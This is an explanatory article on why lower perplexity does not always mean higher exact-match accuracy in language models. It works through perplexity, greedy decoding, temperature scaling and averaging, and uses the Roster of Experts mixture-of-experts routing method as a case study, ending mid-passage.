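# Why Lower Perplexity Does Not Always Mean More Correct Answers from Language Models

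## What perplexity and exact-match accuracy measure

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Perplexity is the standard measure of how good those probabilities are. It is a single number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The two usually improve together, and perplexity takes much less compute to measure, so researchers often compare two versions of a model on perplexity and assume that the one with the lower perplexity is also more accurate. But on problems that need several steps of reasoning, that version sometimes answers no more questions correctly, and sometimes answers fewer.

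### Tokens, held-out text and the formula

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words is given the text "So long and thanks for". It assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

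A fair measurement of perplexity requires text outside the training data, because a model assigns inflated probabilities to sentences it was trained on. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin divide this held-out text into a development set and a test set. Researchers compare candidate models on the development set as often as they like, but they run the finished model on the test set only once or very few times, since repeated testing would slowly tune the model to that set. Validation perplexity is perplexity on the development set, and researchers use it to choose settings.

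For a text of N tokens, the definition in Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, is the usual one:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of this probability is the token's loss, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average loss per token is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity.

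Jurafsky and Martin use the example text "red red red red blue", in a language whose only words are red, green and blue. At every position, Model A gives each word a probability of 1/3, while Model B gives 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others.

| | Model A: probability | Model A: cost | Model B: probability | Model B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each "red" (four of them) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
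| "blue" | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| log-perplexity (average cost) | | 1.099 | | 0.639 |
| perplexity | | 3 | | 1.89 |

A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among three words. Model B has lower perplexity on the whole text because its small gains on four other words together outweigh its much worse prediction of "blue".

Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, because perplexity is averaged per token.

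### Scoring a text and writing one

To compute perplexity, a program gives the model the correct text before each token and records the probabilities the model assigns to that token. For example, the model sees the correct first four tokens when predicting the fifth, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, a term that *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Training works the same way. Because every correct token is known in advance, one pass of the model over the text yields all N probabilities.

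When a model generates an answer, its context contains only the question and what it has written so far, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to every later step. Generating text also requires a rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, model B would always write "red", whether it gave "blue" a probability of 0.1 or 0.01.

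The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the tokens' probabilities. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most applications sample. Greedy decoding is convenient for testing, though, because the same model always gives the same answer to the same question.

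### One word problem, two scores

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people, each with a worked solution of two to eight steps. One problem asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The reference solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6.

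To compute perplexity, the program runs the model once over the problem followed by the reference solution and records the probability of each token in the solution. The problem serves only as context. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the words of the closing phrase, "they each eat 6 cookies", probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The negative log probabilities are 0.69, 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11, their average is 0.36, and the perplexity of the phrase is 1.44. Most of the total comes from "they" and "eat", where the solution could easily have used other words. The answer, 6, adds only 0.11, partly because the 96 needed to calculate it already appears in the supplied text.

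For exact match, the model gets only the problem and writes its own complete solution. The program then extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct answer, 6. The problem scores one if the two answers agree and zero if they do not, and exact-match accuracy is the average over all problems. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the extraction step as a function that returns 2 when given "1 + 1 = 2. The answer is 2." Li and colleagues define the comparison as a character-by-character match, so the extraction rule has to strip a trailing "cookies" first.

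Exact match gives a solution a score of one if its final answer is 6, even if it shares hardly a word with the reference, and zero if it gets 12 × 8 wrong, even if it otherwise follows the reference almost verbatim. But it also gives full marks when bad reasoning leads to the right answer, and Cobbe and colleagues report that this happened in some of their models' solutions.

This is called generative accuracy because the model writes the whole solution. Some tests instead supply several candidate answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Writing out the steps matters for problems like Beth's. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it was trained to write the steps first.

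### Three quantities that share a name

Papers use the word perplexity for three different measurements, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

Perplexity on held-out reference text is the one in the worked examples above, and the word without a qualifier normally means this. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why it is a sound measure of how well a model fits a body of text. Write P for the true distribution of the text, R for the model and L for the length of each sequence. Then

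$$L \cdot \log \text{perplexity} = H(P) + D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, meaning how unpredictable it is in itself, and $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$ is the distance between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the same for every model under comparison. Any difference in perplexity therefore comes from the distance, and the model with the lower score is closer to the text.

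In a second usage, perplexity scores text that the model wrote itself, using the model's own probabilities and no reference solution. Zhou and colleagues study methods that sample many solutions to one problem and then choose among them. They use "perplexity" to mean estimating whether a solution is right from the probability the model assigns to it. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a version that corrects for length, the n-th root of the product of the n token probabilities, which equals one divided by perplexity. A low perplexity here means that the model assigns a high probability to its own text, but the text can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues compare the probability-based estimate with self-consistency, which counts how often each answer appears among the samples. The probability-based estimate converges faster as the number of samples grows, but it typically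 has more of the error that extra samples cannot remove.

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of one model's output as scored by another model. It is common in work on diffusion language models, which revise many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability that such a model assigns to a given text is usually impossible to compute, so researchers have the model write samples and score them with a fixed conventional model, typically GPT-2 Large. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) says the metric is popular because it is simple and takes little compute. *Open CDLM* (2026) warns that it measures how predictable the output is to the scoring model, and is not the generating model's held-out perplexity.

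With $G$ for the generating model, the right-hand side of the formula becomes $H(G) + D_{KL}(G\,\|\,R)$. The entropy is now that of the model under test, so a model can lower its score by writing less varied text. Franca and Tong built an extreme example, an untrained generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus and produces the same gibberish every time. It scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters and 17.1 for real text from the corpus.

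Some definitions fall between these. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can copy a string of bits. Its formula scores the correct bits but feeds the model its own greedy output as context. This matches teacher forcing until the model outputs a wrong bit, after which the contexts differ.

### Why settings need a metric, and why it is usually perplexity

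An inference-time method changes how a trained model runs without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Examples include lowering the sampling temperature, sampling twenty solutions and taking the most common answer, and looking up similar passages in a database and using them to adjust the next-token probabilities.

Nearly every decoding method has a setting that training does not determine, so somebody must choose it. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) observe that temperature, top-k and top-p sampling (the last two restrict the draw to the most probable tokens) give good text only after ad hoc tuning, which depends on the model and the length of the text. Cobbe and colleagues chose a temperature of 0 for single answers and 0.7 for batches of 100 because those values worked best in their trials. Comparing values requires a score computed on held-out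 data, called the validation metric.

Perplexity became the default for practical reasons. Computing it takes one pass over existing text, while exact match requires the model to generate every solution token by token. Perplexity is also smooth. If a new setting raises the probability of a correct token from 0.50 to 0.51, perplexity improves slightly, while exact match changes only when a final answer becomes right or wrong. Training also already minimises perplexity, because the cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. This last reason is weaker for inference-time methods, which only change how the model is run after training.

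Jurafsky and Martin recommend perplexity as a convenient measure that usually tracks performance on real tasks. A lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance, however, so they advise confirming the gain with a test on the task itself where possible. An early example of loss and accuracy moving in different directions comes from GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same problems. Its loss on test problems soon began to get worse, but the share of test problems it solved in a single attempt kept rising almost throughout.

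Researchers had seen a similar gap in generative models before large language models existed. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, found that a model can assign high probability to real data yet produce poor samples, or produce excellent samples yet assign real data low probability. They also questioned the Parzen window estimate, a popular stand-in for likelihood, because it ranked models differently from other estimates and was easy to exploit.

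In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated text from a language model using several decoding methods. They compared the text's perplexity under that model with the model's perplexity on human writing, which was 12.38. The model could write text with a lower perplexity than that, but such text tended to lack variety and repeat itself. Top-p sampling came closest to the human figure, at 13.13, and they argued that a good decoding method should aim for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest possible.

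## Roster of Experts, a method that lowered perplexity without always raising accuracy

Roster of Experts (RoE) is an inference-time method that runs a trained model many times for each token, with small random changes inside the model, and averages the predictions. In *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, Zibakhsh, Samragh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego, used validation perplexity to choose the size of those changes for math problems. Perplexity fell during tuning, but on one math benchmark two of their three models solved no more problems than before.

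### How a mixture-of-experts model picks its experts

RoE works only on mixture-of-experts models. In a conventional language model, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small component, the router, scores each expert for the current token, and the layer runs the k experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. OLMoE-1B-7B, the smallest model in the study, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 of them per token. Each token passes through about 1.3 billion of the model's 7 billion weights.

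Training teaches the router very little about the experts it passes over. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the training loss for a token depends only on the experts that ran, so it does not reflect whether a different set of eight would have predicted the token better. The idle experts might therefore hold useful predictions. According to Zibakhsh and colleagues, running more experts at once does not make use of these predictions, because the model never learned to combine larger sets. They keep the number of experts fixed and vary which ones the router picks. They reason that the model used many combinations during training, so a slightly different one should still predict well.

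### Noisy routing, averaging and the clean cache

To vary the selection, RoE adds a random number to each expert's score before the router takes the top k:

$$\text{chosen experts} = \text{TopK}(R + \tau G,\ k)$$

Here $R$ is the list of router scores and $G$ is a list of random numbers, one per expert, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The routing temperature $\tau$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, sets the amount of noise. When $\tau$ is zero, the router makes its usual choice.

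Adding Gumbel noise to a set of scores and taking the k highest is equivalent to drawing k different experts at random, one after another, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be drawn. For any two experts whose scores differ by $d$, the lower one overtakes the higher one with probability $1/(1+e^{d/\tau})$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose a layer uses two of its four experts, whose scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2. Ordinary routing picks the first two. At a temperature of 0.2, the third expert overtakes the second 38% of the time, while the fourth does so only about 0.15% of the time. At 0.5, the chances are 45% and 7%. Moderate noise mostly swaps experts that the router had scored almost equally.

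For each new token, RoE runs the model 32 or 64 times, each time with different noise, and averages the resulting probabilities for every possible next token. It then chooses the token from this average. The next section gives the mathematical reason that averaging tends to lower perplexity.

Running 32 passes would normally take a great deal of memory. A language model caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. The noisy passes use different experts, so their intermediate results differ, and each pass would need its own cache. *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think* avoids this by running one pass in each batch without noise and letting all the others read the cache that this "clean" pass writes. Noise then affects only the current token, and the cache takes no more memory than in ordinary use. On OLMoE, 64 passes raised total memory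 use by 12% and power use by 20%.

Only OLMoE ran with the clean cache in the accuracy experiments. Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models that failed to improve on this benchmark, used the standard cache, so they differ from OLMoE in more than size.

### Searching for the temperatures

Each layer has its own routing temperature, and the best values must be found by trial and error. If the temperatures are too low, every pass gives nearly the same output as the original model. If they are too high, the router picks unsuitable experts and the predictions get worse. Testing every combination is impractical, since even six candidate values for each of 14 layers would give about 78 billion.

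Zibakhsh and colleagues searched for settings using the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It scores a first batch of settings, separates the best from the rest, and estimates which values are common in each group. It then tries a setting that looks typical of the best group and unusual for the other, and its estimates improve as results come in. To keep the search small, the researchers added no noise to the first and last few layers, where the optimiser tended to reduce it anyway, and capped temperatures at 0.5 because higher values consistently made the model perform worse.

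The search also needs a validation metric. Zibakhsh and colleagues noted that a model can have low perplexity because it assigns a high probability to the reference solution, yet be unable to write a correct solution itself. They considered validation accuracy more faithful, but to save compute they used perplexity for math and accuracy only for the other tasks.

| Benchmarks | Validation metric | Validation problems | Trials |
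|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K, SVAMP, AddSub, SingleEq, MultiArith) | perplexity | 100 | 50 |
| Commonsense (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, Social-I-QA, HellaSwag) | accuracy | 300 | 100 |
| Code (HumanEval, HumanEval+) | accuracy | 50 | 50 |

The larger models got more passes but less noise. These are the settings for the math benchmarks, with the number of noisy layers worked out from each model's depth:

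| Model | Experts per layer (used per token) | Passes per token | Highest temperature allowed | Layers with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 32 | 0.5 | 14 of 16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 (2) | 64 | 0.25 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 (4) | 64 | 0.2 | 14 of 24 |

For Mixtral, then, 50 trials had to find good values for 22 separate temperatures.

### What improved

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared each model with and without RoE on the test problems. They used greedy decoding throughout, so that any difference would come from the routing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. RoE raised accuracy on nearly all of the twelve benchmarks. OLMoE, the weakest of the three models, gained the most, with improvements in math, commonsense and code. Each benchmark has its own scale in the charts, running from one point below the lowest score to one point above the highest,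 so a wide gap on one can represent fewer points than a narrow gap on another.

The exception is MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. RoE did not improve the accuracy of Mixtral or GPT-OSS there, even though tuning had lowered perplexity. Zibakhsh and colleagues attribute this to a known disconnect between perplexity and generative reasoning, and suggest that tuning on accuracy could produce further gains. They also note that RoE has less room to help where a model already does well, and GPT-OSS answered 95.7% of MultiArith problems correctly without RoE.

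### Why accuracy stayed flat on MultiArith

The evidence that perplexity fell comes from the tuning histories, which plot the score of successive trials on the validation problems. These histories would probably show a fall even if RoE were useless. The search range includes zero noise in every layer, which reproduces the original model exactly, and low noise stays close to it. A search that keeps the best of 50 trials will therefore rarely end up worse than where it began. Even if 50 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically beat the average by more than two standard deviations. For the math benchmarks, Zibakhsh and colleagues report accuracy on the test problems but not perplexity, so the paper does not establish how much of the perplexity improvement extended to those problems.

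The tuned temperatures may therefore have overfitted, suiting the 100 validation problems but not math problems in general. This is possible with up to 22 temperatures to set, but I don't expect it to be the main cause. Perplexity is computed from every token of 100 solutions, so it is much less noisy than accuracy on the same problems. Tuning for the code benchmarks used accuracy on just 50 problems, so each problem moved the score by two points, yet RoE still raised accuracy on the test problems. A later section works out how many validation problems a tuner needs.

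The ceiling is a good explanation for GPT-OSS. The model missed about four problems in a hundred, so even if RoE had fixed a quarter of its mistakes, accuracy would have risen by only one point. But Zibakhsh and colleagues give the 95.7% figure only for GPT-OSS and do not argue that Mixtral was close to its limit.

The remaining possibility is that perplexity fell on new problems but the model's answers did not improve. The reference text may be part of the reason. GSM8K comes with written solutions, whereas the original MultiArith gives only an equation and a number for each problem. *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think* does not specify which text it used to compute perplexity. If it was the equation, the tuner was rewarding RoE for predicting text quite unlike the step-by-step answer the model writes.

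The benchmarks tuned on accuracy do not show whether the choice of tuning target explains the math results, because they differ from the math benchmarks in other ways. The commonsense tasks had three times as many validation problems and twice as many trials. They also required no writing, since the program picked the supplied answer with the highest log-probability. Better probabilities directly improve scores on such a test, but on a math problem they must first change the text the model writes. Perplexity was still of some use as a guide for math, because OLMoE's temperatures came from the same perplexity search and its math accuracy rose.

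A direct test would tune RoE for one benchmark twice, once on perplexity and once on accuracy, and measure both on the test problems. Zibakhsh and colleagues report no such run. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Test perplexity after tuning on perplexity | Test accuracy after tuning on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity is a poor guide | falls | rises |
| Temperatures overfit the validation problems | falls little or not at all | rises if the validation set is large enough |
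| The model is near its ceiling | falls | hardly changes |

In one experiment, they gave all layers the same temperature, raised it in steps of 0.05, and measured task performance at each step. Accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, and the peak came at a different temperature for each task. They did not also plot perplexity against temperature, which would have shown whether perplexity was lowest where accuracy peaked.

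### What later experiments found about routing noise

Several 2026 papers changed the routing of the same or similar models and measured accuracy on generated answers. Their results suggest another reason GPT-OSS might not improve, which is that greedy answers depend very little on the experts that a moderate amount of noise swaps.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, ran five mixture-of-experts models, including GPT-OSS-20B, with half the usual number of experts per token. Accuracy under greedy decoding barely changed on 120 competition math problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts, the router gave a few experts clearly higher scores, but the scores from about fifth place down were nearly the same. *Elbow-Based MoE Routing* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice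 test of general knowledge, did not change when low-ranked experts were replaced with random ones from anywhere below the point where the scores level off.

RoE's noise also has the most effect here, because near-equal scores are the easiest to reorder. Swapping these experts can slightly change the probabilities in every pass, which is enough to change perplexity without changing the most probable token.

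The low-ranked experts did matter when the model wrote many solutions to one problem. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from two models at an ordinary temperature of 0.7. With roughly half the experts active, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell substantially. They then built Expert-Sample, which always keeps the top experts and draws the rest at random. For GPT-OSS-20B, it keeps three and draws the fourth from those ranked 4th to 16th. Each solution takes its own random route, and Expert-Sample, unlike RoE, does not average anything.

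Expert-Sample was tested with one default setting for all models and tasks, and judged by accuracy. A separate reward model, trained to score reasoning, picked the best of 32 solutions. With Expert-Sample, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 55.7% on the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, and from 53.5% to 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Random routing can therefore help this model find correct answers, but in this experiment it helped by adding variety across solutions, which RoE's averaging removes before each token is chosen.

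Yoon and colleagues measured how much the choice of experts matters for individual tokens. They used the models' own solutions to hard math problems, limited to those that reached the correct answer. At each token, they replaced the router's selection of experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn using Gumbel noise, and recorded the probability the model then gave to the next token in the solution. They called a token confident if its average probability across the alternatives was above 0.9, and fragile if it was 0.5 or less. The figures below are for the final layer.

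| Model | Type of token | Share of tokens | Probability from the router's selection | Probability from the best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | confident | 71.8% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | fragile | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | confident | 52.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | fragile | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

A better selection of experts would have made a large difference to GPT-OSS on about one token in eight. But RoE cannot find the best selection, because that requires knowing the correct token, so it can only average over random ones. For GPT-OSS, the router's own selection ranked among the top ten of the 33 on 45% of fragile tokens, compared with the 30% expected by chance. It was usually better than a random alternative, but rarely the best.

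The same paper reports that in Qwen3-30B, the difference between the router's selection and the best one on fragile tokens grew from 11.4 percentage points in the first layer to 12.8 in the middle and 20.4 in the last. RoE adds no noise near the end of the model, to protect the predictions from harmful noise. This also means RoE can't improve the selection in the last layer, where a better one would help most.

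Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPER*, reuse RoE's noisy passes in a larger system that works on many solutions in parallel. They mainly criticize RoE for being "always-on", since it uses the same extra compute on every token, however easy. HyPER applies the noisy passes only when the model's confidence is low and the parallel solutions disagree. At other times it starts new solutions or lets the current ones continue. It also makes the passes less likely to select the same experts, and it fixes the routing temperature at 0.5 without any search. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 8 to 10 percentage points over earlier methods that use extra compute at inference, with 25% to 40% fewer tokens. These gains cannot be attributed to the noisy passes alone, because HyPER also discards weak solutions and uses a new voting rule.

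### Does a 7B model with RoE match a 10.5B one?

The most prominent claim for RoE is that it lets a 7-billion-parameter model match one with 10.5 billion parameters. Zibakhsh and colleagues based this on perplexity alone. They tuned OLMoE's routing temperatures on the validation part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 50 trials for each number of passes. They then measured perplexity on the test part, so the drop was measured on held-out text, unlike in the math experiments. Using a scaling law, a formula relating a model's size to its loss, they estimated that an ordinary model would need 10.5 billion parameters to match the perplexity RoE reached with 32 passes.

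Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in model size. They found that loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so a model that is 50% larger has a loss only 3% lower. If the original perplexity was 10, for example, RoE would need to reduce it only to about 9.3 to count as a 10.5B model. A 1% error in the loss would change the estimated size by about 14%.

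Kaplan and colleagues derived their law from conventional models, which use every weight for every token. Mixture-of-experts models need their own laws because their quality depends on their total size, how many experts they have, and how many they use. Tian and colleagues developed such laws in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2026) and tested them with a model that matched a 6.1B conventional model using less than a seventh of the compute. The 10.5B figure might be different under such a law.

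According to the abstract of *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, RoE uses 30% less compute than the larger model, but the experiments measured 30% less time per token and 25% less added memory. Thirty-two passes through OLMoE involve far more arithmetic than one pass through a model 50% larger. They finish quickly because a graphics processor with spare capacity can run them in parallel. A busy server would use that capacity to answer other users' requests.

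With the clean cache, averaging more passes lowers RoE's perplexity but does not improve text sampled directly from the averaged probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing a token from the average of several models' predictions is mathematically the same as picking one model at random and drawing from its predictions. The same holds for RoE's passes, so the program could run one noisy pass per token, plus the clean pass that maintains the cache, and produce text with essentially the same distribution as with 32 passes.

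Greedy decoding is different, because the most probable token in the average may not be the most probable in any single pass. All the accuracy results for RoE use greedy decoding, so the extra passes could help there. But those results use temperatures tuned separately for each math, commonsense or code benchmark, not the ones tuned on Wikipedia text. Zibakhsh and colleagues did not test whether a 10.5B model would answer as many questions correctly as OLMoE does with RoE.

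## Why a more probable token can leave the output unchanged

Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives to the right token, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. A method can therefore make many correct tokens more probable without changing the model's solutions, as long as the most probable token at each step stays the same. Zibakhsh and colleagues used greedy decoding for every accuracy result with Roster of Experts.

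### Probability and rank

Suppose a model must choose between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.55. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability, so the right token's perplexity is 2.22. If a new setting raises the right token's probability to 0.49, its perplexity falls to 2.04, but greedy decoding still picks the wrong token, which now has a probability of 0.51.

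The table shows this change and three others, again with a single rival.

| Probability of the right token | Perplexity | Fall in log-perplexity | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 → 0.49 | 2.22 → 2.04 | 0.085 | wrong both times |
| 0.49 → 0.51 | 2.04 → 1.96 | 0.040 | wrong, then right |
| 0.05 → 0.40 | 20 → 2.5 | 2.079 | wrong both times |
| 0.60 → 0.95 | 1.67 → 1.05 | 0.460 | right both times |

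The only change that corrects the answer has the smallest effect on perplexity. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.05 to 0.40 lowers log-perplexity about fifty times as much but does not correct the answer.

With more than two candidates, a token's probability is an even weaker guide to its rank. A token with a probability of 0.30 ranks first if fourteen others have 0.05 each, while a token with 0.49 ranks second if another has 0.51. Greedy decoding would output the 0.30 token but not the 0.49 token, even though the 0.49 token has the lower perplexity (2.04 versus 3.33).

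Under greedy decoding, a small change in the probabilities can alter the output only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If a new setting moves every token's probability by at most 0.02, the chosen token can change only where the top two were within 0.04 of each other. Where the gap was larger, perplexity can change while the model still picks the same token.

Perplexity still limits the number of wrong choices. A token with more than half the probability always ranks first, so if greedy decoding picks a different token from the reference, the reference token has a probability of at most 0.5 and a loss of at least 0.693. If a text has a log-perplexity of 0.07, the model's first choice can differ from the reference on at most about one token in ten. This helps explain why a far better model usually has both lower perplexity and more correct answers. Two settings of the same model typically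 differ much less, and the limit is too loose to show which one makes fewer wrong choices.

By contrast, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 would write the right token 49% of the time instead of 45%, so the change in the first row would produce a few more correct answers.

### Why changing the temperature never changes a greedy answer

Temperature gives the cleanest example of perplexity moving while the output stays fixed. The last layer of a language model gives each token $k$ a score $z_k$, known as its logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing them all by the temperature $T$:

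$$p_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing every token's score by the same positive temperature leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. If the second token is the right one, its perplexity falls from 3.33 to 2.99, and if the first is right, its perplexity rises from 1.67 to 2.12. Greedy decoding picks the first token before and after the change. The context at the next position is therefore the same, and the order is again unchanged, so the whole greedy solution is identical.

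Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large neural networks were often much more confident than accurate, and proposed this rescaling as a remedy. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Their method, temperature scaling, picks the single temperature that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out data.

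Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of model and dataset, covering both images and documents. In all 19, log-loss fell and accuracy stayed exactly the same. The table gives their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with log-loss converted to perplexity. It also includes two other calibration methods, which can change the order of the classes.

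| Method | Log-loss | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 1.498 | 4.47 | 72.17% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.044 | 2.84 | 72.17% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.207 | 3.34 | 71.59% |
| Histogram binning | 1.438 | 4.21 | 65.22% |

Histogram binning groups predictions by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with a value fitted to the outcomes. It does this separately for each class, so the class with the highest confidence can change. Here it lowered the loss slightly but reduced accuracy by seven points. Choosing between the first and last rows by loss alone would mean picking the less accurate classifier.

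Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that, among methods that multiply the list of logits by a matrix and add a fixed list of numbers, only temperature scaling preserves the top choice for every input. A method that preserves the top choice may also add an equal amount to every logit, but this cancels out in the softmax. The paper also shows that log-loss has a single lowest point as the temperature varies, provided the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. At that point, the model's actual loss equals the expected loss calculated from its own probabilities.

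Temperature acts on one token at a time in a language model, and with sampling it changes the text, sometimes unexpectedly. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a model that writes two binary digits. The first is slightly more likely to be a 1. The second is close to a coin flip after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. Lowering the temperature makes an opening 1 more likely, so over part of the temperature range more of the texts end in a near coin flip and the output becomes less predictable.

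How much a model can lower its perplexity this way depends on how badly calibrated it is. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but chain-of-thought reasoning and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning both make their calibration worse. A reasoning model may therefore be able to lower its perplexity considerably without changing any of its answers.

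In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) measured this part of the loss separately by splitting log-loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that an ideal adjustment of the probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, which reflects how well the model tells the classes apart. For neural networks, the loss after temperature scaling is a practical estimate of refinement error, and the drop in loss from scaling estimates calibration error.

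During the training of an image classifier, the two terms reached their lowest points at different times, and the version with the lowest validation loss was best on neither. A different rule fits a temperature after every pass over the training data and keeps the version with the lowest loss after scaling. On tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, this rule often led to higher accuracy than choosing by raw loss. The results were less clear on small or easy datasets.

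Guo and colleagues had seen a related pattern while training a CIFAR-100 network. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, its test loss began to rise while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at separating the classes but also becoming overconfident. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same two trends when they trained on GSM8K.

### What averaging guarantees

Averaging several predictions lowers log-loss because of the shape of the logarithm. The cost of a token rises steeply as its probability approaches zero, so one very low probability adds more to the loss than one equally high probability saves. If $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the probabilities that K passes give to the right token, Jensen's inequality states that

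$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(-\log p_k\right)$$

The loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. Suppose one pass gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Their losses are 0.223 and 1.609, which average 0.916. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693. The inequality holds for each token of a reference text, so it also holds for the log-perplexity of the whole text.

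Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that this holds for every convex loss function, meaning one whose curve bends upwards, as log-loss does. They also prove that the expected loss never rises as more members join the average, provided the members are interchangeable. The noisy passes in Roster of Experts are interchangeable because each draws its noise independently from the same distribution. But each additional pass helps less. When the passes differ only moderately, the loss that further averaging could remove after n passes is roughly proportional to 1/n, so 32 passes already achieve about 97% of the total gain.

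The inequality provides no guarantee about rank. In these invented examples, three passes choose between the right token and a single rival:

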